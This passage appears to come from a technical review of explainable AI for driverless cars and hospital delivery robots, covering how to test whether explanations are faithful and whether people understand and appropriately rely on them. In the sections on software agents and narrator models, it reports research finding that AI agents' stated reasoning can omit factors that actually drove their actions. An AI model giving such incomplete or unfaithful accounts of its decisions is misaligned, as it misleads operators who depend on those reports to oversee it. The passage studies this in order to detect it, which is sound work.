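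The way engineers design these models makes weak coupling less surprising. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) observes that in most earlier work, the reasoning serves as an extra explanation rather than a separate step that controls the car. *GridDriver* (2026), by contrast, presents a model that predicts a path, driving indicators and an explanation together. Its tests found that language influenced the planning, though problems remained with visual grounding and consistency. A buyer should ask for this kind of measurement on the particular model, since the presence of written reasoning is very weak evidence that it influences the driving.

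### What software agents leave out

Software agents often write down their reasoning before they act. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator with a known reference action for every decision to find where agents' actions stop matching their reasoning. Agents almost always took the action they said they had chosen, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. Agents sometimes stated a rule and then misapplied it, and when Haiku did this, it erred on the side of caution 99.5% of the time.

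The measured mismatch also depended heavily on how the decision was recorded. Those low figures come from agents that put their decision in an explicit tag. When Wang extracted the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to between 22% and 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. An engineer should give the agent a fixed field for its decision before concluding that it doesn't do what it says.

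An agent's stated reasoning can match its action and still omit a factor that affected it, so Wang's mismatch rate of about 1% doesn't show how complete the reasoning is. Suppose a purchasing agent writes "Courier B is fastest" and books Courier B, but would have booked Courier A if A had been cheaper. The statement matches the action but leaves out the price. To count omissions, an engineer has to change the price, see whether the choice changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the price. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which models left out altered inputs that had demonstrably affected their answers. The omission rate would depend on which factor the engineer altered, so each agent needs its own test with the factors that matter in its job.

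Sometimes, though, the written reasoning does influence the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge studied agents in simple grid worlds described in text. When they transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. The agents' internal states also often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their behaviour reflected them. An agent can therefore describe its situation correctly and still base its action on something else.

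Some researchers train models so that the reasoning matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests a model that decides whether to intervene by comparing its decision after complete reasoning, after reasoning cut short, and after neutral filler. It then adds a bonus during training:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1+0.3\,\text{dep})$$

The term "dep" records whether finishing the reasoning led to a different decision than cutting it short. A correct decision earns 1.3 points if the decision changed and 1 point otherwise. This rewards reasoning that affects the decision, but the reasoning could still leave out other factors that affect it.

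A separate language model that narrates a robot's behaviour is less able to report the real cause, because it takes no part in the decision. *Triggers and Diagnostics* describes a narrator that receives the state and the action and has to explain the action. This task presupposes that the action makes sense. Given a stopped robot and a cleaner, the narrator could easily write "Stopped for a person", even if the robot stopped for another reason. Vineis and colleagues require every statement to cite the log, which would prevent the narrator from inventing people but not from making this error, because the cleaner is in the log.

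### Testing "Stopped for a person"

Engineers can test the message about the cleaner by changing the scene and seeing whether the robot still stops. They can only do this if the log lets them reconstruct the decision. For every stop, it should contain:

- the raw data from all sensors, with times
- the software and map versions, and any random seed
- the objects the robot detected, and the rule or threshold that stopped it
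- any command from the emergency-braking system or bumper
- the exact message, and the data the software used to write it.

Engineers should first replay the log of the robot's stop 20 times without changing anything. If the robot stops in only 14 of those replays, the log lacks something that affects the decision, or the software has a random element. Later comparisons have to use 14 stops in 20 replays as the baseline.

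Next, they remove the cleaner, which is the factor the explanation cited. Removing only one factor can mislead, so they should also remove the reflection, the main alternative cause, and then remove both together. Here is how often the robot would stop in 20 replays under four simple explanations of what happened.

| Replay | Only the person matters | Only the reflection matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
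|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Person removed | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reflection removed | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot still stops without the cleaner, the message might be wrong, or it might be incomplete because the cleaner and the reflection can each stop the robot. To tell which, engineers can put the cleaner back and remove only the reflection. If the robot still stops, either one is enough to stop it, and the operator needs to know about the reflection because the robot won't restart when the cleaner leaves.

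Removing a person from a recording also means removing the traces they leave in it. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three image-editing methods and chose the one that best removed shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. They also discarded edits that left evidence behind, such as the red glow of a vanished car's tail lights. For a cleaner on a wet floor, the edit must also remove the cleaner's reflection from the image and legs from the depth data. It may be easier to stage the scene in a real corridor and ask the cleaner to step away, much as the researchers did with the traffic cone.

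The engineers should then change things that the message doesn't mention, which they can choose using the categories in Chembu and colleagues. An "active" object affects what the vehicle is doing now, a "dormant" one could soon do so, and a "distractor" has no plausible effect. A nurse in a doorway is dormant because the nurse could step out. A poster on the wall is a distractor, so removing it should not change the number of stops. If removing the cleaner cuts the stops from 20 to 4, but removing the poster cuts them from 20 to 6, the robot is probably reacting to the editing, and the cleaner accounts for a difference of only two stops.

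Changing factors that the message doesn't cite is the only way to find causes that nobody has thought to include in it. Engineers can't test every factor, but they can use incident records to choose where to start. If stops explained as "for a person" cluster between six and seven in the morning, the floor is an obvious factor to test.

A replay can show whether the robot would have stopped at a given moment. If the replayed robot drives on where the real one stopped, the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have seen, so a simulator has to generate everything after that. This limit matters for long chains of events. Removing the linen trolley at 10:09 prevents the stop in passage B, so the explanation "Trolley ahead" passes the test. To find the earlier error, the engineers have to go back to 10:02, correct the label on the fire door and simulate the trip from there.

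Engineers can check with little effort whether explanations are consistent across thousands of stops. If the cleaner stands two centimetres further left and the robot stops in the same way, the message shouldn't change from "person" to "position lost". Some sudden changes are legitimate, for example when a person crosses the distance at which the robot has to stop. Passing this check on its own is weak evidence that the messages report the real cause, because software that printed "Stopped for a person" at every stop would also pass.

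The number of stops to test depends on how much error the hospital can accept. If 60 randomly chosen stops all pass, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of messages are unfaithful, since $0.95^{60}$ is about 0.046. But most random stops involve beds and people in dry corridors, where the message is usually right, so the hospital needs a separate sample of stops on wet floors. Until the software passes that test, "Stopped, cause unclear" is a better message for wet floors.

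### What passengers make of a wrong explanation

Passengers and operators will meet some wrong explanations however carefully engineers test. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) studied how people react to them. In the study, 232 people watched videos of a simulated driverless car in situations such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a vehicle cutting in. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with only the car's explanation changing. An accurate explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The low-error version gave the wrong reason for braking, a cyclist, and the high-error version also gave the wrong action, merging right.

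| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference was highly significant. Errors also had a larger negative effect when acting on them would have been dangerous. In the high-error version, a wrong action that would have caused a crash lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points.

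Kaufman and colleagues' experiment can't show whether getting the action right matters more than getting the reason right, although they suggest that designers who can improve only one should start with the action. The ratings don't really support that order, since all four fell further when the reason became wrong than when the action became wrong as well. But the action was wrong only when the reason was already wrong, which left the ratings less room to fall.

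The participants watched 10- to 30-second videos online, faced no danger, and reported what they would do rather than doing it. Their average age was 23.6, and many were recruited from an undergraduate pool. Seeing the same drive three times with different explanations may have made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real trip. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but a hospital shouldn't expect its operators' comfort to fall by the same amount.

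The errors were also easy to see, because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but the hospital operator can't see a reflection in the depth data. An unfaithful explanation that sounds right may therefore not reduce the operator's trust in the robot, and the operator will go on waiting for people to move.

### Is it wrong to mark down the driving?

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the driving, since the driving never changed. The lower ratings make sense, because participants were rating their confidence in the car's ability, which covers more than the few seconds they had just watched. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have a fault in its vision, and that fault could affect its driving next time.

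Whether the inference is fair depends on where the explanation comes from. Suppose one hospital robot in 20 has a faulty camera. If the same camera data feeds both the driving and the messages, a faulty camera might produce a wrong message half the time, and a sound one 2% of the time. After one wrong message, the chance that the camera is faulty rises from 5% to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.02}\approx 57\%.$$

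If a separate language model writes the messages and makes mistakes equally often whatever the camera's state, the chance stays at 5%. The operator should lose confidence in the messages but not in the robot.

The participants couldn't know which kind of car they were watching, so some loss of confidence was reasonable. But they repeatedly saw the car drive well, even when its explanations were absurd. This suggests that the explanations and the driving were not closely connected, which was a reason to limit the loss of confidence. However, a few minutes of good driving are weak evidence about rare failures. The experiment can't show whether participants lowered their confidence by the right amount, because it didn't establish how likely the car was to fail in other situations.

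Kaufman and colleagues consider giving passengers separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, so that a faulty explanation doesn't reduce trust in a car that drives well. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Separate indicators would probably mislead people in a design like CW-Net. When the display reported a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the planner was at fault, and a safety driver who trusted the planner less was right to do so.

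Unlike the operators, the hospital's engineers know how their robot produces its messages, so when a message is wrong, they should check the sensors and planner as well as the wording. If the replay shows that the robot drove correctly, they should also tell the operators, who may otherwise start taking over when the robot is working properly.

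## Testing whether people understand an explanation

Suppose the hospital corrects its wet-floor messages, so that the operator's map shows "Stopped: floor reflection" whenever a reflection is the cause. A new operator may still think the robot has stopped because the floor is slippery and will soon move on. The message is faithful, but the operator has misunderstood it. Replaying logs won't reveal this, so someone has to test the message on operators.

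A test of an explanation can measure whether operators like the message, whether they feel that they understand the robot, whether they actually understand it well enough to tell what it will do next or where it will fail, and whether they do their job better, for example by sending a porter sooner. Many studies measure only liking or the feeling of understanding, then conclude that an explanation works.

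*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), the source of a satisfaction scale that later studies often borrow, mixes satisfaction with understanding. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Confidence is also easy to mistake for understanding. In *CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that announce how they are about to move, 16 people rated the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action." To test whether they could predict it, the researchers would have had to stop the robot and ask them what it would do next.

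### Equal satisfaction with empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, separated liking an explanation from understanding it by giving some people "placebic" explanations, which have no useful content. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical couples and single people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everybody practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third got nothing more, and another third also got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefit in the long run. The rest got a real explanation, for example that this person would live long and should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Then all three groups did ten new cases without explanations.

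People who had practised with real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. But the two groups given explanations rated their satisfaction with the software agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in their accuracy.

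The advantage over no explanation is less certain than the advantage over an empty one. It was significant for the bonus money participants earned for accurate answers, but not for the error in years (p = 0.07). The result on equal satisfaction was also close to the 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.048).

Participants who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error). This doesn't show that satisfaction is even a rough measure of understanding, because participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, and filled in the questionnaire after the test. They may simply have been pleased with a good score. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Researchers who want to know how an explanation feels to use should therefore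 ask before the test.

### Better awareness, slower work

Better understanding doesn't guarantee better performance. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied the two separately, using a robot teammate in Minecraft.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. Every two minutes, the researchers froze the game, blanked the screen and asked multiple-choice questions. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and its questions follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. In this experiment, the questions covered what the robot and the human player were doing, what the robot took into account when choosing, and what it would do next.

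Each participant saw one episode with no explanation, one with a short status text and one with the robot's full decision tree. Neither explanation changed what people perceived, probably because everybody could already see both players' screens. Both explanations improved comprehension, but only the decision tree helped people predict what the robot would do.

In the second experiment, 30 people built a house with the robot as fast as they could, without interruptions. Novices finished sooner with the status text than with no explanation, but the decision tree did not speed them up. Experts took longer with explanations. Even so, participants overall rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

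Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it only slowed them down. The split between experts and novices needs some caution because the researchers divided participants into 17 experts and 13 novices after noticing two clusters in how fast people built the house alone. Another team should define expertise in advance and repeat the experiment before anyone designs separate displays for the two groups.

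*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance. The findings above may help explain why. If an explanation can raise ratings and slow people down at the same time, two sound studies of it can reach opposite conclusions because they measure different things.

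### What each instrument can show

| Instrument | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust questionnaires | Whether people like the explanation and feel they understand | Whether they are right |
| Predicting the next action | Whether people can anticipate the system in the cases tested | Whether they know the cause |
| Questions on limits and causes | Whether people know where the system fails and what would change its behaviour | Whether they will use that knowledge under pressure |
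| SAGAT | What people know about the situation at that moment | How they perform without interruptions |
| Workload scales | How demanding the task felt | Whether the effort was useful |
| Takeover and response times | How quickly people act | Whether they understood, or did the right thing |

Questionnaires are still worth using, because operators may switch off a message they hate. But self-reports can't establish that anyone understood more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, explanations written by a language model raised self-reported understanding and trust among 128 people.

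Prediction tests are easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out two problems with them in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. An explanation that mentions the next action gives the answer away, and people may guess correctly. If three-quarters of stopped robots restart by themselves, an operator who always predicts a restart scores 75% without understanding anything.

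Asking people for predictions before and after an explanation shows how much each person improves. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the new method as with no explanation or with two other methods. Some of the gain over no explanation could come from seeing the same problem a second time, so a before-and-after study also needs a control group that predicts twice and reads an uninformative text in between.

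Using a language model in place of human predictors saves money and avoids fatigue, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can bypass the explanation. If it predicts correctly without using the explanation, the result doesn't show whether a porter could use it.

Asking people about causes tests their understanding more thoroughly than asking them for predictions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether people can identify what made an agent fail, and has separate hypotheses about satisfaction, trust and mental effort. In the hospital example, an engineer could ask an operator what would have to change for robot 7 to use the main corridor again. An operator who answers "someone has to move the trolley" has not understood that the fire door was misread.

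*Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) notes that SAGAT has the advantage that people can't prepare for the questions. The paper also lists questionnaires such as SART, in which people rate their own awareness, but someone who didn't notice a stopped robot can't report having missed it. The main drawback of SAGAT is that freezing the task to ask questions disrupts it, so Paleja and colleagues ran their timed experiment separately.

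An explanation can also give away the answers to SAGAT questions. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, one explanation was that a pedestrian had "an intention to cross the street". The correct answer to a sample question from the training scene was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street". If the scored questions followed the same pattern, some of the improvement in awareness may have come from reading the caption rather than watching the road. Questions about what the caption implies but doesn't state would avoid this problem.

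Workload scales such as NASA-TLX ask people to rate demands like time pressure and mental effort. A higher score isn't always bad. In the same driving study, explanations of what the situation meant produced the highest workload and the highest trust, possibly because people were working out what was going on. Participants rated workload only once, after all six scenes, so the scores can't show which scene was demanding.

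Response times are noisy, and a fast response may be the wrong one. An operator who takes over within two seconds whenever a robot slows down will have excellent response times while neglecting the other nine robots. Engineers need to report response times together with the errors that people let through and the correct actions they interrupted, which the reliance ratios count. A slower system can also be the more successful one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a drone that takes longer because it has to interact with its user but is more likely to succeed.

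### The design of a sound study

If operators do better with a real message than with no message, the content may have helped, or any message might have drawn their attention to the robot. Adding a third group that sees a message with no explanation lets engineers tell which. This message should be true, about as long as the real one, and appear at the same moment, for example "Stopped: unable to continue at present". Shymanski and colleagues advise against using false or misleading text as the baseline, because doing better than a harmful message proves very little.

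The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Engineers on the project know too much about it, and students lack experience of the job, such as answering a phone call from a ward while a robot is blocking a lift. The task should also be realistic. An operator with one robot to watch and unlimited time may understand a message that would be useless to an operator watching ten.

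Researchers also need to seed errors by deliberately making the system fail or give a wrong explanation in some trials. If the system is always right, researchers can't tell an operator who understands its explanations from one who believes everything it reports. The errors should be ones the real system makes, such as reporting that a person caused a stop when the cause was a reflection.

Finally, the team should write down its main outcome, groups and analysis before collecting data. A team that chooses its main outcome after seeing the results will usually choose one that looks significant, which may be a false positive. For example, if an explanation has no effect and the team tests five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%.

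### Videos, simulators, hidden humans and field trials

Online videos are the cheapest way to reach many people. The driving study just described had 340 participants, and every group given explanations had better situation awareness than the group without, but there was no significant difference between the three amounts of explanation. The researchers suggest that the clips, at 30 to 45 seconds, were too short and unrealistic to engage people, and that viewers could watch the road all the time because they had no other task. Videos are useful for finding confusing wording, but not for testing how people cope while busy.

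A simulator lets people act and lets researchers cause failures without hurting anyone. It can be quite close to the hospital operator's real job, which already consists of watching a map and camera pictures. It is less convincing for the visitor on crutches, who has to judge a heavy machine at close range.

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person plays the system or part of it, so a team can test messages before writing the software. But the hidden person may understand the scene better than the software will, and may step in when a participant seems to be struggling. In *CRiDiT*, the testbed for trust calibration, 8 of 21 interventions came within two steps after a fall in the participant's trust, so researchers could not separate the effect of an intervention from the trouble that prompted it. Scripting in advance what the hidden person sends, and when, removes much of this problem.

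Field trials include the noise, interruptions and habits that other methods leave out, but they cover rare events poorly. If the ten robots make 300 trips a day in total and lose their position once in 1,000 trips, a month's trial will produce about nine losses, shared among all the operators. The hospital could stage more losses with empty containers, but it can't deliberately strand a robot carrying real antibiotics to test whether operators notice. It makes sense to compare wordings with videos first, then test understanding and performance in a simulator, and then use the field trial to look for problems that nobody had thought to simulate.

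### A plan for the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether giving the reason for a stop helps operators predict whether the robot will restart by itself. One group of trained operators sees no message, one sees the empty message and one sees the real reason. They watch recordings from the simulator and answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will it move on within a minute?" Half of the robots move on within a minute, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. None of the messages mentions restarting, because operators could then answer by repeating the message without understanding the reason for the stop.

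The main outcome is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a pilot suggests that operators get 60% right without a message, and the hospital would consider 80% a worthwhile improvement. The team wants 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists, and a two-sided test at 5%. With one prediction per person, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is

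$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.8 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.7. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 81.1, so each group needs 82 people, or 246 in total, which is more robot operators than most hospitals could find.

Asking each person for several predictions reduces the number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers resemble each other. An operator who misunderstands "floor reflection" will probably get every wet floor wrong. Let $m$ be the number of predictions per person, and let $\rho$ measure how alike one person's answers are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. The number of people per group is then roughly

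$$n_m=82\times\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

| Predictions per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 4 | 24 | 33 | 52 |
| 12 | 11 | 22 | 45 |
| 24 | 8 | 20 | 43 |

With 12 recordings and a ρ of 0.2, the study needs 22 people per group, or 66 in total. Doubling the recordings to 24 reduces each group by only two people, and no number of recordings would reduce it below 17. A team that ignored ρ would calculate that seven people per group were enough, because seven people making 12 predictions each produce 84 answers. The pilot should therefore estimate ρ as well as the 60%. The formula is only approximate for very small groups, so the smallest numbers in the table are too low.

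The 12 recordings have to show different stops in different corridors, or the study will only show that people understand a single stop at one wet floor. The hospital should also count the real message as a success only if people do better with it than with no message and better than with the empty message. The chance of passing both comparisons is lower than 80%, so a few extra participants would be wise.

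If only 36 operators are available, with 12 in each group, the study can reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 86% but could easily miss a rise to 80%. Running it is still reasonable as long as the report states this limitation. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, reports that its sample of 15 people, who each tried nine set-ups, was calculated to detect a large effect. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that only six of 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

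In four more recordings, the real-reason group sees a deliberately wrong message, "Stopped for a person", when a reflection stopped the robot. The team analyses these recordings separately. If operators who see the wrong message do worse than those who see no message, the messages may be discouraging them from checking the camera.

The same operators then supervise ten simulated robots, with the messages their group has been using. In one session, the simulation freezes at unannounced moments and the screen goes blank. The operators say which robots have stopped, which of those need help, and which delivery will be late if nobody acts. In another session, the simulation runs without interruption, and the team records how long the operators take to send a porter, whether the porter goes to the right place, and how often they intervene unnecessarily. The operators fill in the workload scale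 straight afterwards, and rate their satisfaction before anyone tells them how they did.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some kind of study with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

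Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the pilots, doctors or security experts who were meant to use the system, and some relied on only two or three experts. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable. Others compared the method's explanation with one that was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.

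The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because a search of titles and abstracts misses studies that appear only in the body of a paper. The search terms were also narrow. A word such as "human" or "user" had to come just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" and "participants" were not on the list, so "a user study with 40 participants" would not have counted. The abstract of *Beyond Satisfaction*, an experiment with 189 people, would not have matched either. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found 121 user studies in its own area alone.

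Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. Surveys based on reading the papers find a somewhat higher share. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about one in 20 of all the papers.

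In a newer survey, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the share of papers with user studies was lower, at 11%. A language model classified the survey's 617 papers, which came from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with a manual check on 88% of the answers checked, but there were only 25 of them. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which neither survey covered.

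A better estimate for new methods from machine-learning conferences is that between one in ten and one in five were tested with people, rather than fewer than one in a hundred. An engineer who picks a published method will still usually find no evidence that anybody understood its explanations. Practitioners rarely run these tests themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They found that 11.8% had run a user study, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem.

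### A measure that builds in its own result

Some teams would like software to measure trust continuously and correct it while people work. In *CRiDiT*, 15 people used a chatbot with such software for hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each step, the software compared an estimate of the person's trust, $H$, with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, $M$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta=H-M$$

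A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counted as over-trust, and a gap of the same size in the other direction counted as under-trust.

$M$ started at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. $H$ started at an average of 0.658, based on a questionnaire. The average gap, $H - M$, was therefore −0.267, so the software reported under-trust before anyone had used the chatbot. Even with the most generous threshold, a person needed to average about 6.1 out of 7 on the questionnaire to count as well calibrated. Some items measured privacy concerns and risk aversion, but nobody had reversed their scores, so more worry counted as more trust.

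The scoring also affected the later results. A hidden observer decided what counted as evidence about the chatbot and entered it by hand. A correction to a faulty answer counted in the chatbot's favour, so all nine corrections raised $M$. In the six cases where the software had diagnosed over-trust, the gap shrank every time. Explanations that only added context didn't count as evidence, never raised $M$, and narrowed the gap in only one of four over-trust cases. The paper recommends corrections for over-trust because of this pattern, but raising $M$ would have narrowed those gaps even if the participants had ignored the corrections.

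Timing caused another artefact. When the observer planted a fault, $M$ fell before the participant had seen the faulty answer, while $H$ could change only after the participant had rated it. In one session, the largest gap, 0.384, arose this way, and the software recorded it as over-trust before the participant had a chance to react.

The paper reports most of these problems and presents the study as a test of the software, not as evidence of how people behave. But a company could copy the formula and leave out the caveats. For example, the hospital might start $M$ at 0.88, the robot's success rate, and convert an operator's trust rating of 5 out of 7 to 0.67, as *CRiDiT* would. The screen would then encourage the operator to rely on the robot more, even near glass doors, where it is wrong 40% of the time.

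Before recruiting anyone, an engineer can check whether the software's formula produces results regardless of how participants respond. The engineer should run the software on a session in which nothing has happened, one with random answers, and one where the simulated person never changes their mind. If it still reports under-trust at the start or a successful correction later, those results come from the formula.

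## Do explanations lead people to rely on a system appropriately?

An operator can understand an explanation and still leave the robot on a bad route. Suppose robot 7 mistakes the half-open fire door for a wall again and sets off on a detour with an urgent delivery. The map shows "Main corridor closed at fire door 3" beside a picture from the robot's camera. The explanation can save the delivery only if:

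1. the operator looks at it
2. the operator understands it
3. it differs in some way from what the robot would show if the door really were shut
4. the operator can check it before the detour makes the delivery late
5. the operator acts on the result.

The claim that explanations calibrate trust depends on all five premises. If each holds in 80% of the cases where the robot is wrong, and the premises fail independently, the operator catches only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the errors. If explanations don't help in an experiment, any of the premises may have failed, and experimenters usually can't tell which from the final score.

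Most of the evidence comes from advice tasks, in which a system suggests an answer and nothing happens until the person decides. Supervising a moving system is harder in several ways and needs separate treatment.

### More agreement with wrong advice

In early experiments, explanations made people rely more on an AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes these studies, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have done alone. Researchers had originally hoped that people would notice bad reasoning and reject the answer that came with it.

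In these experiments, it matters whether the people and the AI are equally accurate. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 60% of the time, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, including an explanation with no useful content. Some apparent successes of explanations come from experiments with this kind of accuracy gap.

Language models have made the problem worse because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations increased confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites another study in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong.

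### Looking and understanding

People often ignore the material that would let them check an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which people opened any of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspected that following links was too much trouble, so they put the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer.

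The 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For every claim, the AI gave a verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

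This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. But participants partly used the explanations in place of the evidence. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. If an engineer adds a helpful sentence to a robot's camera picture, operators may stop looking at the picture.

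The substitution did no measurable harm in this experiment. People accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, which is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim and no other task.

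It is harder to show that people understand an explanation than that they pay attention to it, because an explanation can make people more confident without teaching them anything they can use. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which a panel is missing from a pattern. The students first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced its answer, and could change their own answer after each step.

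| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation increased participants' confidence but not their accuracy, although the study was small and could have missed a modest benefit to accuracy. The AI's answer did improve accuracy, with almost no change in confidence.

### Does a wrong answer come with a worse explanation?

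An explanation can only help people sort right actions from wrong ones if it tends to look different in the two cases. Let $a$ be the chance that an explanation looks convincing when the robot is right, and $b$ the chance that it looks convincing when the robot is wrong. After a convincing explanation, the odds that the robot is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

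Near glass doors, the robot is right 60% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 1.5 to 1. If 90% of its explanations look convincing whether it is right or wrong, seeing a convincing one leaves the odds unchanged, and the operator learns nothing from it. If 90% of the explanations for right choices look convincing but only 30% of those for wrong choices do, seeing a convincing one raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

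Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who couldn't easily work out the answers themselves. Five groups of 25 high school graduates saw difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

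| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

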